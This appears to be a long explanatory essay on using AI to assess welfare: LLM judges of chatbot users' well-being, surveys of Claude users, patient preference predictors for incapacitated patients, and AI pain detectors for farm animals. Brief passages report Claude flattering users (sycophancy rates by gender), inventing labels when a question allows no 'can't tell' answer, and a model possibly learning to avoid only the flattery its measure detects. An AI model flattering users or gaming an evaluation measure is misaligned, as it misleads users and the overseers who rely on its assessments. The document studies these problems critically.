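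Claude's answers to questions about users depend heavily on the wording. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of asking for each user's attitude to running. Claude will assign one to everybody, and may decide that a person who wants book recommendations dislikes running because reading is done sitting down. A question about each user's loneliness would have the same problem, because most conversations contain no evidence either way. Unless the question allows "can't tell", Claude will invent an answer for those conversations.

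The Stanford study *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) shows how much a measure of friction depends on its definition. Its researchers first asked Claude whether a conversation contained any friction, including misunderstandings, unmet expectations and rounds of clarification. Claude answered yes for 49.7% of conversations. The question was so broad that a user who had to explain once which spreadsheet she meant could count the same as one who gave up in frustration. The researchers then asked what had gone wrong. Claude could reply that it had detected no friction, but they had started its answer with "The friction occurs when", which made that reply hard to give. The first question had already removed most of the conversations without friction, so the resulting bias was probably limited.

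Outsiders tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read. But people in WildChat mostly chat casually or write stories, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. Anthropic's staff couldn't check the text of the conversations, but the descriptions made them strongly suspect that the phrasing of one of Oxford's questions had misled Claude, so they removed its results. An error that produced plausible descriptions would have been much harder to notice.

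The tool's published accuracy figures don't cover users' feelings. In Anthropic's first tests, which grouped conversations by topic, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit the description of their category. The company warns that it did not validate questions about users' emotional states or Claude's behaviour in those tests, and that nobody should cite the figure as evidence that the tool answers such questions accurately.

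In early results, researchers at Oxford found that warmth from Claude was associated with more positive users, and straightforward help with users who seemed satisfied. Both findings may be true, but Claude rated both its own behavior and the users' feelings from the same transcript, and an error that affects both ratings can create a correlation between them. Suppose Claude's warmth and users' feelings were unrelated, each with a variance of 1, and that a generally friendly transcript pushed both ratings up by the same error, with a variance of 0.5. The two ratings would then have a correlation of 0.5/1.5, or 0.33, caused entirely by the shared error. Questionnaires filled in by users would avoid this problem, because they wouldn't share Claude's errors.

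In METR's part of the pilot, researchers asked Claude to estimate how long coding tasks would have taken without AI, and found that its estimates correlated with known times from an earlier study of developers. The pilot's study of feelings was harder to verify because it had no such record for comparison.

Some of the tool's mistakes make Anthropic look worse, not better. The tool's instructions encourage Claude to name harmful behaviour clearly, and Claude tends to find a problem when asked for one. According to Anthropic, the tool can label agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". So the same model that overrates empathy when it grades a response may exaggerate harm when asked to look for it. A company could unintentionally make its effects on the same users look good or bad by choosing which question to ask.

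### Asking the users

In December 2026 Anthropic published the study of Claude users mentioned at the start, which avoids some of these problems because people rated their own lives. Anthropic surveyed 2,192 users in March and 624 of them again in September, and also drew on interviews and data on how they used Claude. In March, about 70% said their lives were going well or very well (News, *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds*, 2026). Anthropic described this as similar to the general public, but noted that other surveys used different questions and scales.

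Such answers are much better evidence for a claim about level than a judge's scores, but they don't show what Claude contributed. The participants were paid volunteers, and heavy users and subscribers were overrepresented. People who can afford a subscription may have been more satisfied than average before they used Claude, in which case matching the public would be a slightly disappointing result. The study had no comparison group of people who don't use Claude, so it can't separate Claude's effect from prior differences in satisfaction.

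Time spent with Claude had almost no relationship with how people were doing. HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες* (2026) adds that not even the heaviest 1% of users showed lower well-being. If that means 1% of the participants, it is about 22 people, and their average has a margin of error of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. That group is too small to reveal an effect the size of the 0.10 change in loneliness found in the randomised trial in which people gave up AI for two weeks.

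How people used AI seemed to matter more. Those who said they used it deliberately and felt in control scored higher on life satisfaction, relationships, self-knowledge and confidence in their abilities. This finding is convenient for a company that sells access to AI, since it suggests that the remedy lies with the user. It may be right, but people who feel in control of their lives will probably give positive answers about both their AI use and everything else. Diario TI notes that Anthropic wrote the questions itself and that they are not validated scales, so nobody yet knows how well they distinguish control over AI use from a general sense of control.

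One result suggests that these ratings may not measure quite what they seem to. Participants who said a skill had got worse since they started using AI rated their own capabilities no lower than other participants rated theirs, but they rated their relationships lower. Anthropic's researchers suppose that many people now count what they can do with AI's help as part of their own ability. If so, a person could lose the ability to write or program unaided and still give their capabilities a perfect score.

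The least comfortable finding for the company is that young people became less confident in their abilities. On a five-point scale, confidence fell from 4.21 to 4.12 across the 624 people who answered twice, and by 0.27 among those aged 18 to 24. Changes in their use of Claude didn't explain the fall. Many young people also start a degree or a job in September and meet others who know more than they do, which could lower their confidence. A comparison with people of the same age who don't use Claude would help to settle this, and Anthropic is planning a study that includes them.

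The dropout described earlier also makes the other results hard to interpret. Life satisfaction didn't change significantly among the 28% who answered both times. But if it had fallen by 0.2 points among the 72% who didn't, the average for the whole group would have fallen by 0.14. The study would not have detected this decline, even though it is larger than the fall in confidence that made the headlines.

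A version of Claude conducted the interviews. Infobae's *Uno de cada cuatro jóvenes dice que hace algo peor* (2026) reports that, of 535 people who discussed their skills, 80% named one that was new or had improved, and 15% named one that had got worse. People may be more open with a machine than with a stranger, or they may be reluctant to tell Claude that it has made them worse at their jobs. Anthropic could test this by giving a random half of the participants a human interviewer or a plain form.

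The usage data also showed an encouraging decline in flattery. Between spring and September, the share of conversations containing flattering answers from Claude fell from 8% to 1% for women and from 2.6% to 0.5% for men. Anthropic has also measured sycophancy in conversations where people sought guidance, and says this research shaped the training of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. That is a good use of the research, but Goodhart's law applies, because a model may learn to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the measure detects. Huang and colleagues addressed this problem by having practitioners rate their chatbot again after training, and the same step would make Anthropic's figures more convincing.

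### OpenAI's studies

OpenAI had already done comparable work with the MIT Media Lab. Engadget's *Joint studies from OpenAI and MIT found links between loneliness and ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI analysed more than 40 million ChatGPT interactions and surveyed some of the users, while MIT followed people's use of ChatGPT for four weeks. Emotional conversations were rare overall but made up a large part of the activity of a small group of heavy voice users, a pattern that an average over all users would have hidden.

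In MIT's study, people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and socialised less. Anthropic found that time hardly matters, but the two studies covered different products and addressed different questions, so their findings don't necessarily conflict. Neither study had a comparison group that went without the chatbot, so neither shows what the chatbot caused.

The details also show why a single score for "emotional use" would be a poor guide. MIT Media Lab reports that personal conversations were associated with greater loneliness but, at moderate levels of use, with less emotional dependence. Conversations about impersonal matters tended to increase dependence, especially among heavy users. A company that monitored only emotional conversations for signs of dependence would have missed these impersonal ones.

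### A benchmark from outside

ImpactBench, which MIT released in October 2026, simulates users, so it doesn't need any company's data. It turns 26 existing benchmarks into 809 metrics, each describing a behaviour that a reader could observe in a conversation, labelled as good or bad for people. The ten models that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. The gap between the best and worst models was 38.6 points for avoiding harm and 15.9 points for being helpful.

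These results are less flattering than most of what companies publish about themselves. They also rest on an LLM judge, which agreed with experts 83.3% of the time, as mentioned at the start. The researchers also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.667, a measure that corrects for chance agreement. Together these figures imply that the judge would have agreed with experts 50% of the time by chance alone, so its actual agreement was well above chance.

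An error rate of one in six still matters for the extreme scores. On learning and skills, models avoided undesirable behaviour in just 16.3% of evaluations, the lowest result. If the judge is equally likely to err whether or not a model avoided such behaviour, models that never avoided it would still score about 16.7%, so the true figure could be close to zero. Near the middle of the scale the errors mostly cancel, and the overall 53.1% would become about 55% after correction. Rankings were less stable, and changed with the benchmark, the age of the simulated users and the weight given to each metric.

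ImpactBench scores how models behave, not what happens to people afterwards. A model that encourages a lonely user to phone a friend earns credit, whether or not a real user would make the call. The judgement that such behaviour benefits people comes from the experts and benchmarks that supplied the metrics. The simulated users may also be too easy to help. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* explains that each one pursues a hidden aim over several turns and makes typing errors, which makes the conversations more lifelike. But Sabour and colleagues describe a common fault in simulated therapy clients: they confide too early, accept advice without resistance and solve their problems in one session. Emotional support was among the models' strengths, but if ImpactBench's users share this fault, the scores may overstate how well the models would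 support someone like Dana.

### The case for letting companies do this

Companies can reasonably argue that somebody has to study real use, and that they hold the data. Nobody outside Anthropic could have found out how often Claude flatters women compared with men. Public collections such as WildChat don't contain a representative mix of conversations, and simulated users can't show whether an AI improves people's lives. If companies stopped judging their own effects on users, the result would mostly be that we knew less about those effects.

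Anthropic has also published findings that don't help it sell Claude, including the fall in young people's confidence and users' higher approval of conversations with disempowerment potential. Most of the weaknesses described above come from the company's own lists of limitations. In the Insights pilot, its agreements with the outside groups limited its review to privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, and left the researchers free to publish inconvenient results. Anthropic altered or removed under 5% of the categories in each study and explained why. It has separately offered $5 million for independent work on measuring how AI affects users' well-being.

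Critics think this is far too little. In *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, Mills Rodrigo (2026) blames much of the public's ignorance on deliberate secrecy by the large companies. The pilot only partly addresses that criticism. Anthropic chose three groups it already knew, paid for the analysis, helped to phrase the questions and kept the data on its own servers. The analysis included no data from business customers. Outsiders can judge the studies a company publishes, but they cannot know which questions it decided not to ask.

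Anthropic's advice to others is stricter than some of its own practice. Its guidance on well-being evaluations recommends checking automated graders against human experts, considering a different model as the scorer, and reading a sample of transcripts by hand. In Insights, Claude grades conversations with Claude, and nobody reads the transcripts. Anthropic has a reasonable justification, since sending private conversations to a competitor's model or to human readers would violate users' privacy. But some users already agree to share their conversations, and Anthropic relied on them to check its labels in 2025. It could ask such users how they were feeling, have Claude and another company's model guess their answers from the transcripts, and publish how often each model was wrong.

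## Can AI speak for patients and animals that cannot speak for themselves?

Researchers can check an AI's guess about a user's mood by asking the user, but they can't ask a cow or a patient in a coma, so the AI's errors are much harder to find in those cases.

Suppose a car hits Dana and leaves her unconscious with a severe brain injury. She can't breathe without a machine, and her doctors doubt she will wake up. She hasn't named anyone to make decisions for her. In such cases, most American states give doctors a ranked list of relatives to consult (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*). Under that list, Dana's doctors would consult the sister she no longer sees.

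### What her sister has to work out

Funer and Hempeler (2026) write in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital can't make their own decisions when important ones come up. They describe a widely accepted order of standards for deciding on a patient's behalf. Doctors first look for wishes the patient has expressed, ideally in an advance directive, a document recording the treatment the patient would want. If there are none, Dana's sister should use substituted judgement, which means choosing what Dana would have chosen. If nobody knows enough about Dana's values to do that, her sister should choose what is in Dana's best interests.

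*Paediatric Preference Prediction* points out that substituted judgement combines a factual question with a moral claim. In Dana's case, the question is what she would decide if she could, and the claim is that her doctors ought to act on the answer. AI could help answer the question, but it can't establish that the doctors ought to act on that answer.

Relatives often wrongly predict which treatments a patient would want. Shalowitz and colleagues summarise a systematic review of 16 studies in which researchers asked people which treatments they would want in situations such as a coma after a stroke, and separately asked each person's surrogate, usually a relative, to predict the answers. Across 2,595 pairs and 19,526 paired responses, surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than those assigned by law, and discussing treatment beforehand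 didn't improve accuracy. In several studies, doctors predicted less accurately than relatives.

These situations were all hypothetical. Dana's sister would have to decide while frightened and grieving, and might well be less accurate than someone filling in a questionnaire. The patients were guessing too, since few of them can have known what they would want after months in a coma.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance. Whether their 68% accuracy is better than chance depends on how the patients' answers were divided. If the answers were split evenly, surrogates did much better than a coin toss. But if 70% of patients gave the same answer to a question, someone who always guessed that answer would be right more often than the surrogates, without knowing anything about the patient.

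### Predicting from similar people

A Patient Preference Predictor is a program that estimates which treatments a patient would want when she can't speak for herself. Researchers survey many people about the treatments they would want and record details such as their age, sex and religion. The program then bases its estimate on the answers of people similar to the patient.

Shalowitz and colleagues tested a very simple version, based on surveys of the American public. Their rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate again, and otherwise doesn't. In the scenarios where they could compare the rule with surrogates, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates in 78.4%. The researchers suspect these scenarios were easier than the rest, which would explain why surrogates did better than their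 usual 68%.

The rule and the relatives make different mistakes, though. In one survey that the researchers cite, 75% of adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. If 100 such patients were split the same way, the rule would predict "no treatment" for all of them, which would be right for 75 and wrong for the 25 who would want to live. Relatives who were right three quarters of the time about both groups would also be right about 75 patients, including about 19 of the 25 who would want to live. Anyone with unusual values therefore has good reason to prefer a relative, even if the program is just as accurate overall.

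More detailed data could reduce this problem. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first predictor built with machine learning. The researchers used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used information that hospitals usually have on record, and a third added more detailed information about the person's preferences. Accuracy reached 70.6%, and all three models were more accurate than the participants' partners.

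How good this figure is depends on how the participants' answers were divided, as with the relatives' 68%. The models also had an advantage over the partners because they had learned from other participants' answers, while each partner could rely only on knowing one person.

### A model of one patient

Critics object that even an accurate population predictor does not account for a patient's own reasons. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) tried to answer this objection in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. They describe a 26-year-old woman in a vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A population predictor might predict that most young women like her would refuse it. The researchers propose fine-tuning a large language model (training it further) on her emails, posts,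 medical records and earlier treatment decisions. Doctors and relatives could then question this "digital psychological twin", which might indicate that she herself would want the feeding to continue.

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that such a model faces a dilemma. If Dana once wrote to a friend that she would never want to live on a machine, her sister and doctors should read the message itself, which makes the model unnecessary. The model may even make matters worse, because fine-tuning removes the context. Her sister and doctors can't learn from the model whether Dana was joking, how long ago she wrote the message or whether she had just come back from a funeral.

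If Dana never wrote anything relevant, the model will still answer, probably in her style, but it will draw on patterns from the general text it first learned from. At best it then works like a population predictor with less reliable statistics. Her sister can't tell whether an answer is based on Dana's own writing or on that general text, and she may find it very hard to doubt one that sounds like Dana.

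Marchegiani would use AI to search a patient's writings instead. Her proposed tool would find statements that bear on the decision, sort them into those for and against the treatment, and quote them with their dates and sources. The family and doctors would decide what the statements mean.

Her argument is convincing when the evidence is one clear statement, but weaker when the evidence consists of many small hints. Suppose the search finds ten remarks, each 1.3 times as likely to come from someone who would refuse the ventilator as from someone who would accept it. Each remark is weak evidence alone, but if they are independent, together they multiply the odds of refusal by 1.3¹⁰, or about 14. An exhausted relative reading ten quotations is unlikely to weigh them that well, but a good statistical model might.

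Ten remarks by one person are rarely independent, since they may all express the same mood, and nobody has shown that fine-tuning combines such remarks correctly. If a prediction included the quotations it was based on, the family could at least check them.

Another problem is that the largest collection of Dana's writings is probably her evening chats, in which a chatbot agreed with her for months about her sister. A model fine-tuned on those chats could easily predict that Dana wouldn't want her sister at the bedside. Another AI would have helped to create that preference, and Dana can no longer reconsider it.

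### The case for building it anyway

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply to their critics. They accept that rewording a question can change a language model's answer, but point out that the same is true of people. They think the important question is whether the model does better than the relatives who would otherwise decide, which only experiments can settle. They also hope that a prediction based on information about the patient would comfort relatives, who often suffer lasting guilt and doubt.

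They cite two results as encouraging. One is the Swiss predictor, which two of their critics, Starke and Jox, helped build. The other is a study in which language models given interviews with people predicted a wide range of their attitudes and values with about 85% accuracy. Neither tested their proposal. The Swiss models learned from survey data, not from one person's writings. In the interview study, as Marchegiani points out, the researchers put each transcript into the model's instructions instead of fine-tuning the model. She adds that years of messages wouldn't fit in the instructions, though this obstacle shrinks as models become able to read more text at once.

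As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not finished or formally tested their prototype, so its accuracy is unknown. In *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, Nolan, Balch and colleagues used simulated critical-care decisions to test whether language models could take into account patient values they were given, which is easier than working those values out from old emails. *Patient preference predictors revisited* reports that, 18 years after the original proposal, no hospital or clinic had adopted a preference predictor of any kind.

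Earp and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully validate such a predictor. Dana can't say whether its answer is right, and she never will if the doctors act on it and she dies. If she recovers, the experience may have changed what she wants. Researchers therefore test predictors the same way they tested relatives, against healthy people's answers about imagined illnesses.

Those answers also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. Suppose a predictor matches people's original answers 85% of the time, and 30% of people have since reversed theirs. If its errors are unrelated to who changed their mind, it matches their current wishes only 64% of the time (0.85 × 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.3). The same limit applies to relatives' predictions and to advance directives that people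 haven't updated.

### Predicting a choice is not assessing welfare

A preference predictor is right if it predicts the choice the patient would have made, even if that choice would have been bad for the patient. For example, a Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion that would save his life. An accurate predictor would predict his refusal, but this wouldn't show that he is better off without the blood. What a patient would choose and what would be good for him are nearly the same question only on a theory that equates welfare with getting what one wants.

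A patient's preferences and welfare can also diverge over time. Shalowitz and colleagues imagine a 70-year-old man with severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. Suppose that before his illness he would have refused antibiotics in this condition, but that he now seems to enjoy his meals and the garden. The predictor estimates what he wanted before his illness, whereas an assessment of his welfare must start from how he is now. Earp and colleagues agree that carers should find out what such a patient currently wants, as far as he can express it.

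Funer and Hempeler add that even a perfect prediction lacks the authority of a decision. Drawing on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, they argue that writing an advance directive is an act of will, not merely evidence of a preference. Similarly, even if a customer is certain to sign a loan agreement, she owes nothing until she signs it. They would prefer that AI help people think about their wishes and write them down in time. Both sides could accept a use that other ethicists have suggested to Earp and colleagues, in which the predictor drafts an advance directive and the person corrects it while she still can.

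People seem open to patient preference predictors. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% would want a predictor to help with decisions if an accident left them unable to decide. In a smaller study, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates were in favour, but one concern raised was that hospitals could use predictors to limit expensive treatment. Some supporters list lower costs as an advantage. A hospital that saves money whenever a predictor's answer is "no treatment" has a financial interest in which predictor it buys, and the patient can't object.

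### What a pain detector learns

A cow has never been able to state her wishes about treatment, so anyone deciding for her has to go by her best interests. Developers of AI for animals usually narrow best interests to something they can try to detect, such as pain.

A typical pain detector is trained to match the labels "pain" or "no pain" on photographs or videos. Some researchers film an animal before and after a procedure that should hurt, such as castration, and label the later film "pain". Others ask trained observers to score the images, often with a grimace scale, which lists facial signs such as narrowed eyes or changes in ear position. The system can learn to match these labels without measuring what the animal feels, because the labels are based only on whether the animal had the procedure or whether an observer thought it was in pain.

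An AI system trained to detect pain from films of animals before and after surgery might learn to detect the effects of anaesthesia instead. *From facial expressions to algorithms* (Chiavaccini, Gupta and Chiavaccini, 2024) notes that inhaled anaesthetics can alter the facial expressions of mice, rats and horses for several hours. It also describes experiments in which piglets castrated with a painkiller scored the same on a grimace scale as piglets castrated without it. The painkiller may have had little effect, or the scale may not have been measuring pain.

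Human opinions can be consistent and still wrong. In *The Sheep Grimace Scale as an indicator of post-operative distress and pain*, people judged 66 photographs of sheep, half taken before surgery and half afterwards. Their ratings on the scale agreed closely (0.92, where 1 is perfect), but only 68.2% of their judgements matched when the photograph was taken. The published error rates imply that they saw pain in 15 of the 33 sheep that hadn't had surgery. An AI that copied these people perfectly would make the same mistakes, and its developers could still truthfully report that it agreed with experts.

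A similar doubt applies to a well-known system for laboratory mice. According to *Faces of time*, the system detected pain with 94% accuracy, and its scores had a correlation of 0.75 with human scores.

Researchers can label an animal's behaviour with more confidence than its feelings because they can see the behaviour. *Cat Royale Comprehensive Dataset* (Hartley, Ho and colleagues, 2026) provides 813 video clips of three cats living with a robot arm that offered them games, with labels for what the cats were doing. A label can correctly record that a cat chased a feather, but researchers would have to infer whether she enjoyed it, and they can't do that through better video analysis alone.

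### Bulls, software and two veterinarians

*Comparing the performance of deep learning video-based models and trained veterinarians* (Feighelstein, Tomacheuski and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI and people recognise pain in bulls. According to *AI Can Detect Cow Pain Better Than Humans*, Faunalytics' summary for animal advocates, the researchers used 34 three-minute videos of 17 bulls. Each bull was filmed once before it was sedated for castration and once three hours after the operation, before it received further pain relief. The researchers counted "no pain" as the correct answer for the first video and "pain" for the second.

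| Assessor | What they judged | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Two veterinarians, in person | The whole animal, knowing whether it had had surgery | 88% |
| The same two, six months later | The whole animal on video, in random order | 72% |
| AI | Only the face, in the same videos | About 97% |

The AI's figure follows from its published error rates, which correspond to a single mistake in which it classed a bull as free of pain after surgery.

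The comparison slightly favoured the AI. The researchers trained it on the labels "before" and "after", so any visible difference between the two situations could help it, including stress or a trace of anaesthetic. The veterinarians were scoring pain, so one who correctly judged that a bull was barely in pain three hours after surgery would have been marked wrong. The researchers think lingering anaesthetic is unlikely to explain the result, because the bulls were sitting up. They acknowledge that the bulls had gone without food for 48 hours before surgery, which may have caused stress.

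With 17 bulls, the figures are also uncertain. Getting all 17 "no pain" videos right is consistent with a true accuracy on such videos of anywhere from about 80% to 100%. Suppose 50 animals in a herd of 1,000 are in pain and the system catches 47 of them. If it correctly identifies all 950 pain-free animals, every alarm is real. If it correctly identifies only 81% of them, it also raises about 180 false alarms, and only about one alarm in five is real.

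Accuracy often drops when a system meets animals it hasn't seen before. In *Automated acute pain prediction in domestic goats using deep learning-based models*, Chiavaccini and Gupta (2024) report that their models were right about 80% of the time in ordinary tests, but averaged just above 60% when tested only on goats left out of training. If the same goat appears in both training and testing, a model can do well by recognising the goat. Accuracy also varies with species and method. For cats, *Artificial Intelligence in Veterinary Neurology* gives accuracies of about 77% for systems that measure the positions of facial features and 65% for those that work directly from the image.

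High overall accuracy can also hide a complete failure on something rare. *Comparing Temporal Averaging and Transformer Encoders for Video-Based Cattle Behavior Classification* describes a model that classified about 86% of cattle videos correctly. Most of the 542 videos showed cattle standing or lying down, and only six showed them chewing the cud. The model recognised none of the cud-chewing it was tested on and assigned high confidence to its wrong answers. A farmer could not use it to find cattle that had stopped chewing the cud, which can be a sign of illness.

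### From pain to welfare

Even a perfect pain detector would measure only part of an animal's welfare. A sow may be free of pain and still be bored, frightened or unable to turn round. Researchers have no direct measure of what an animal experiences over its life, so they check welfare scores against indirect signs such as posture, injuries, illness and whether the animal approaches people or avoids them.

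*AI for One Welfare*, by Foris, Sheng and colleagues, describes how uncertainty enters at each step of building a system to assess animal welfare. Developers have to choose which signs to use, find reliable labels for them, install cameras that survive dirt and collisions, and combine the results. Current farm audits have no validated signs of what animals feel. Scientists broadly agree on which signs matter but not on how to weigh them, partly because they have different ideas of a good life for an animal. As with Dana, two systems could record the same facts and still produce different rankings of a clean, healthy cow that never goes outside and a muddy one on pasture with a slight limp.

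Foris and colleagues also tested whether a general-purpose model, GPT-4o, could tell if a cow is clean, one of the simplest signs of welfare. They gave it instructions from a standard audit, along with examples, and showed it eight photographs each of hind legs, hindquarters and udders. Half the photographs in each set showed a dirty body part. With the images cropped to the right body part, the model was correct 71% of the time for hind legs, 62% for hindquarters and 52% for udders, compared with 50% for guessing. It recognised every dirty hind leg, but its scores imply that it also called nearly six in ten clean ones dirty.

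GPT-4o is an old model, the test was very small, and a current model would probably do better. But developers can find and correct a model's mistakes about dirt far more easily than its mistakes about suffering, because they can check the photograph for a dirty leg but can't see suffering in it.

### Who pays for the monitor

A chatbot's user is usually the person whose approval its developer wants. On a farm, the farmer buys an AI welfare monitor and decides whether to renew the contract, while the cow bears most of the consequences. If the developer improves the monitor by learning what customers like, it learns what suits farmers.

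The conflict can arise even if the monitor's estimates are perfectly accurate, because someone has to decide when it should raise an alarm. Let *p* be the probability that a cow is in pain, *L* the loss from leaving her untreated and *c* the cost of checking her. A check is worth making when

p × L > c, or p > c/L

Suppose a check costs €10 of a worker's time. If a lame cow would lose €100 worth of milk, the farmer gains from an alarm whenever the chance that she is lame is above 10%. If a cow's pain would cost him only €20, he gains only when the chance that she is in pain is above 50%, so a cow with a 30% chance gets no visit. If the calculation also counted her suffering, at €80, the total loss would be €100 again and someone would check on her. Testing the accuracy of the estimated chances wouldn't reveal this difference, because the estimates are the same in both cases.

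Foris and colleagues warn that systems may miss problems in order to keep the number of alarms manageable. Companies often keep their methods secret, so outsiders can find it hard to tell when this happens. *Video-Based Automated Lameness Detection for Dairy Cows* describes a commercial monitor, CattleEye, that films cows as they leave the milking parlour. In a test on 903 cows, its scores matched those of veterinarians more than 80% of the time after researchers merged the four grades into two. The company doesn't disclose the neural network behind the scores. The test is useful evidence that the monitor detects lameness, but with only two grades it doesn't show how well the monitor distinguishes sound cows from those in the mildest abnormal grade.

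Supporters reply that farmers' and animals' interests largely overlap. Ludovica Chiavaccini, who led the goat study, told the University of Florida (2024) that animals in pain gain less weight and are less productive, and that farmers increasingly recognize the need to control pain. Software can also watch every animal all night, which no veterinarian can do. The argument is strong for lameness, which costs farmers money and makes cows suffer. A monitor that catches more lame cows helps them even if the farmer bought it for commercial reasons.

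The argument is weaker when pain is brief or costs the farmer little. In Chile, sheep farmers recognise that castration and tail docking cause intense pain, yet 86% to 93% of them give no painkillers, according to *Clinical validation of the Unesp-Botucatu acute pain scale in sheep*. They would learn nothing new from a pain detector. In Northern Ireland, 27% of sheep farmers did not use anti-inflammatory drugs for pain relief. The two surveys used different questions, but pain relief evidently depends on more than someone noticing the pain.

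Faunalytics' *Automated Pain Detection In Farmed Animals* summarises a paper by critics who question whether automated pain detection mainly serves to reduce suffering or to raise production under the guise of care. They object that it treats pain as only physical signs and leaves out its social and emotional side. They add that some prey animals have evolved to hide pain, which would make a detector miss it. They don't reject the technology, but want rigorous tests of whether it measures pain and how its use affects animals.

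Critics worry that monitoring could change farming itself. If software watches the animals, a farmer can keep more of them with fewer workers. Faunalytics notes that animals can become more fearful of people when they have less contact with them. Foris and colleagues describe a "rebound effect", in which owners rely on the monitor and stop checking the animals. A detector could then be accurate about each cow and still leave the herd worse off, if the farmer would have noticed problems that it can't detect.

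Foris and colleagues argue that giving control to people who care only about protecting animals would create other problems. Such groups might promote unvalidated measures of emotion, or build expensive tools that don't fit the way farms work and that few farmers would use. The researchers want animal welfare scientists involved from the start, but concede that few established ways to do this exist. A more limited step would be to let someone other than the farmer, such as a veterinarian or certifier, see the probabilities and set the level that triggers an alarm, though somebody would still have to pay for the extra checks.

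### Cows on green pasture

AI can also misrepresent how animals live when it isn't asked to assess their welfare. In *The erasure of intensive livestock farming in text-to-image generative AI*, Sheng and Tuyttens (2025) asked DALL-E 3, then ChatGPT's image generator, for pictures of livestock farming. Even when they asked for realistic images, it tended to show dairy cows on pasture and pigs rooting in mud, although most farmed animals in industrialised countries live indoors with little space.

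The cause was largely a hidden step, which OpenAI had introduced to reduce bias, in which the system rewrote each request before generating the picture. When the researchers suppressed the rewriting, the images came closer to modern farms, with cows feeding through metal barriers and pigs on concrete floors.

This is evidence that one product makes farms look better than they are by default, which newer image generators may not do. Drawing a farm is also a different task from judging how its animals are doing, and GPT-4o made the opposite kind of mistake when it called clean cows dirty. The finding matters most when a question leaves out details. Someone who asks a chatbot whether dairy cows have good lives, without saying how they are kept, relies on the model to fill in the conditions. If it assumes a meadow, its answer could be wrong for most dairy cows even if it is correct for the ones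 it describes.

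## How can an AI's assessment of welfare be checked?

Suppose the company behind Dana's chatbot announces that 80% of its users are doing well, based on an LLM judge's reading of their conversations. An evaluator could test this claim in at least ten ways, each of which can expose some errors but will miss others.

| Check | Error it can catch | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| State what is claimed, and for whom | A score for tone presented as a score for welfare | A clear claim that is false |
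| Compare with self-reports the judge hasn't seen | Misread feelings | Mistakes people make about themselves |
| Ask again after some weeks | Effects that fade or appear late | Changes that would have happened anyway |
| Compare with a randomised group without the system | Changes that would have happened anyway | Harm to a few people, hidden in the average |
| Give the judge evidence of outcomes | Failures that read well in the chat | Outcomes that nobody recorded |
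| Include cases known to be bad | A judge that approves of everything | Kinds of harm nobody thought to include |
| Hide or swap the system's name | Favouritism towards a name | Favouritism towards a familiar style |
| Use judges from other developers | The quirks of one family of models | Mistakes that all the models make |
| Reword the questions | Answers that depend on the phrasing | A bias that survives every phrasing |
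| Compare errors across countries and groups | Errors that cancel out in the average | Errors about people missing from the sample |

An AI judge can be consistent and show no favouritism but still be wrong about how people are doing, so comparing its assessments with people's lives comes before testing the judge itself.

### Comparing the claim with people's lives

Nobody could test the company's announcement, because it doesn't define "users" or "doing well". A testable version would be that 80% of adults who used the chatbot on at least four days in September will rate their life satisfaction at 6 or more out of 10 in October.

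The evaluator also needs to know whether the company is claiming that its users are doing well or that the chatbot made them better off. A model that predicts users' life satisfaction well may still be wrong about whether the chatbot raised it. Li and Ji (2026), in *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong*, tested three small, older language models on data from 59,508 people in 62 countries, collected in an experiment on 11 ways of changing attitudes to climate change. The models predicted people's beliefs and policy views reasonably well, but their estimates of how much each method had changed people's answers were off by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, roughly twice the error of a simple regression.

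Next, the evaluator compares the judge's scores with users' own answers to a questionnaire that the judge hasn't seen. The judge can do well on this test just by repeating what users said in the chat, so the evaluator should report accuracy separately for people who never mentioned how they felt. The evaluator should also exclude any user whose conversations the company used to tune the judge, because the judge may do well by recognising them.

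Sincere answers given straight after a conversation can mislead. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute had 2,302 people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. People felt better afterwards, though the improvement was smaller for those who discussed a problem. Two to three weeks later, both the improvement and the difference between the groups had gone. About 95% of participants answered the later questionnaire, so researchers can follow people up for that long without losing many of them.

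Three quarters of the people who got personal advice later said they had followed it, and their well-being had improved more than that of people who hadn't. This doesn't show that the personal advice worked, because people in the control group who followed tips about their hobbies gained at least as much. Following any advice may be good for people, or those who tend to say they followed advice may also tend to say they feel better.

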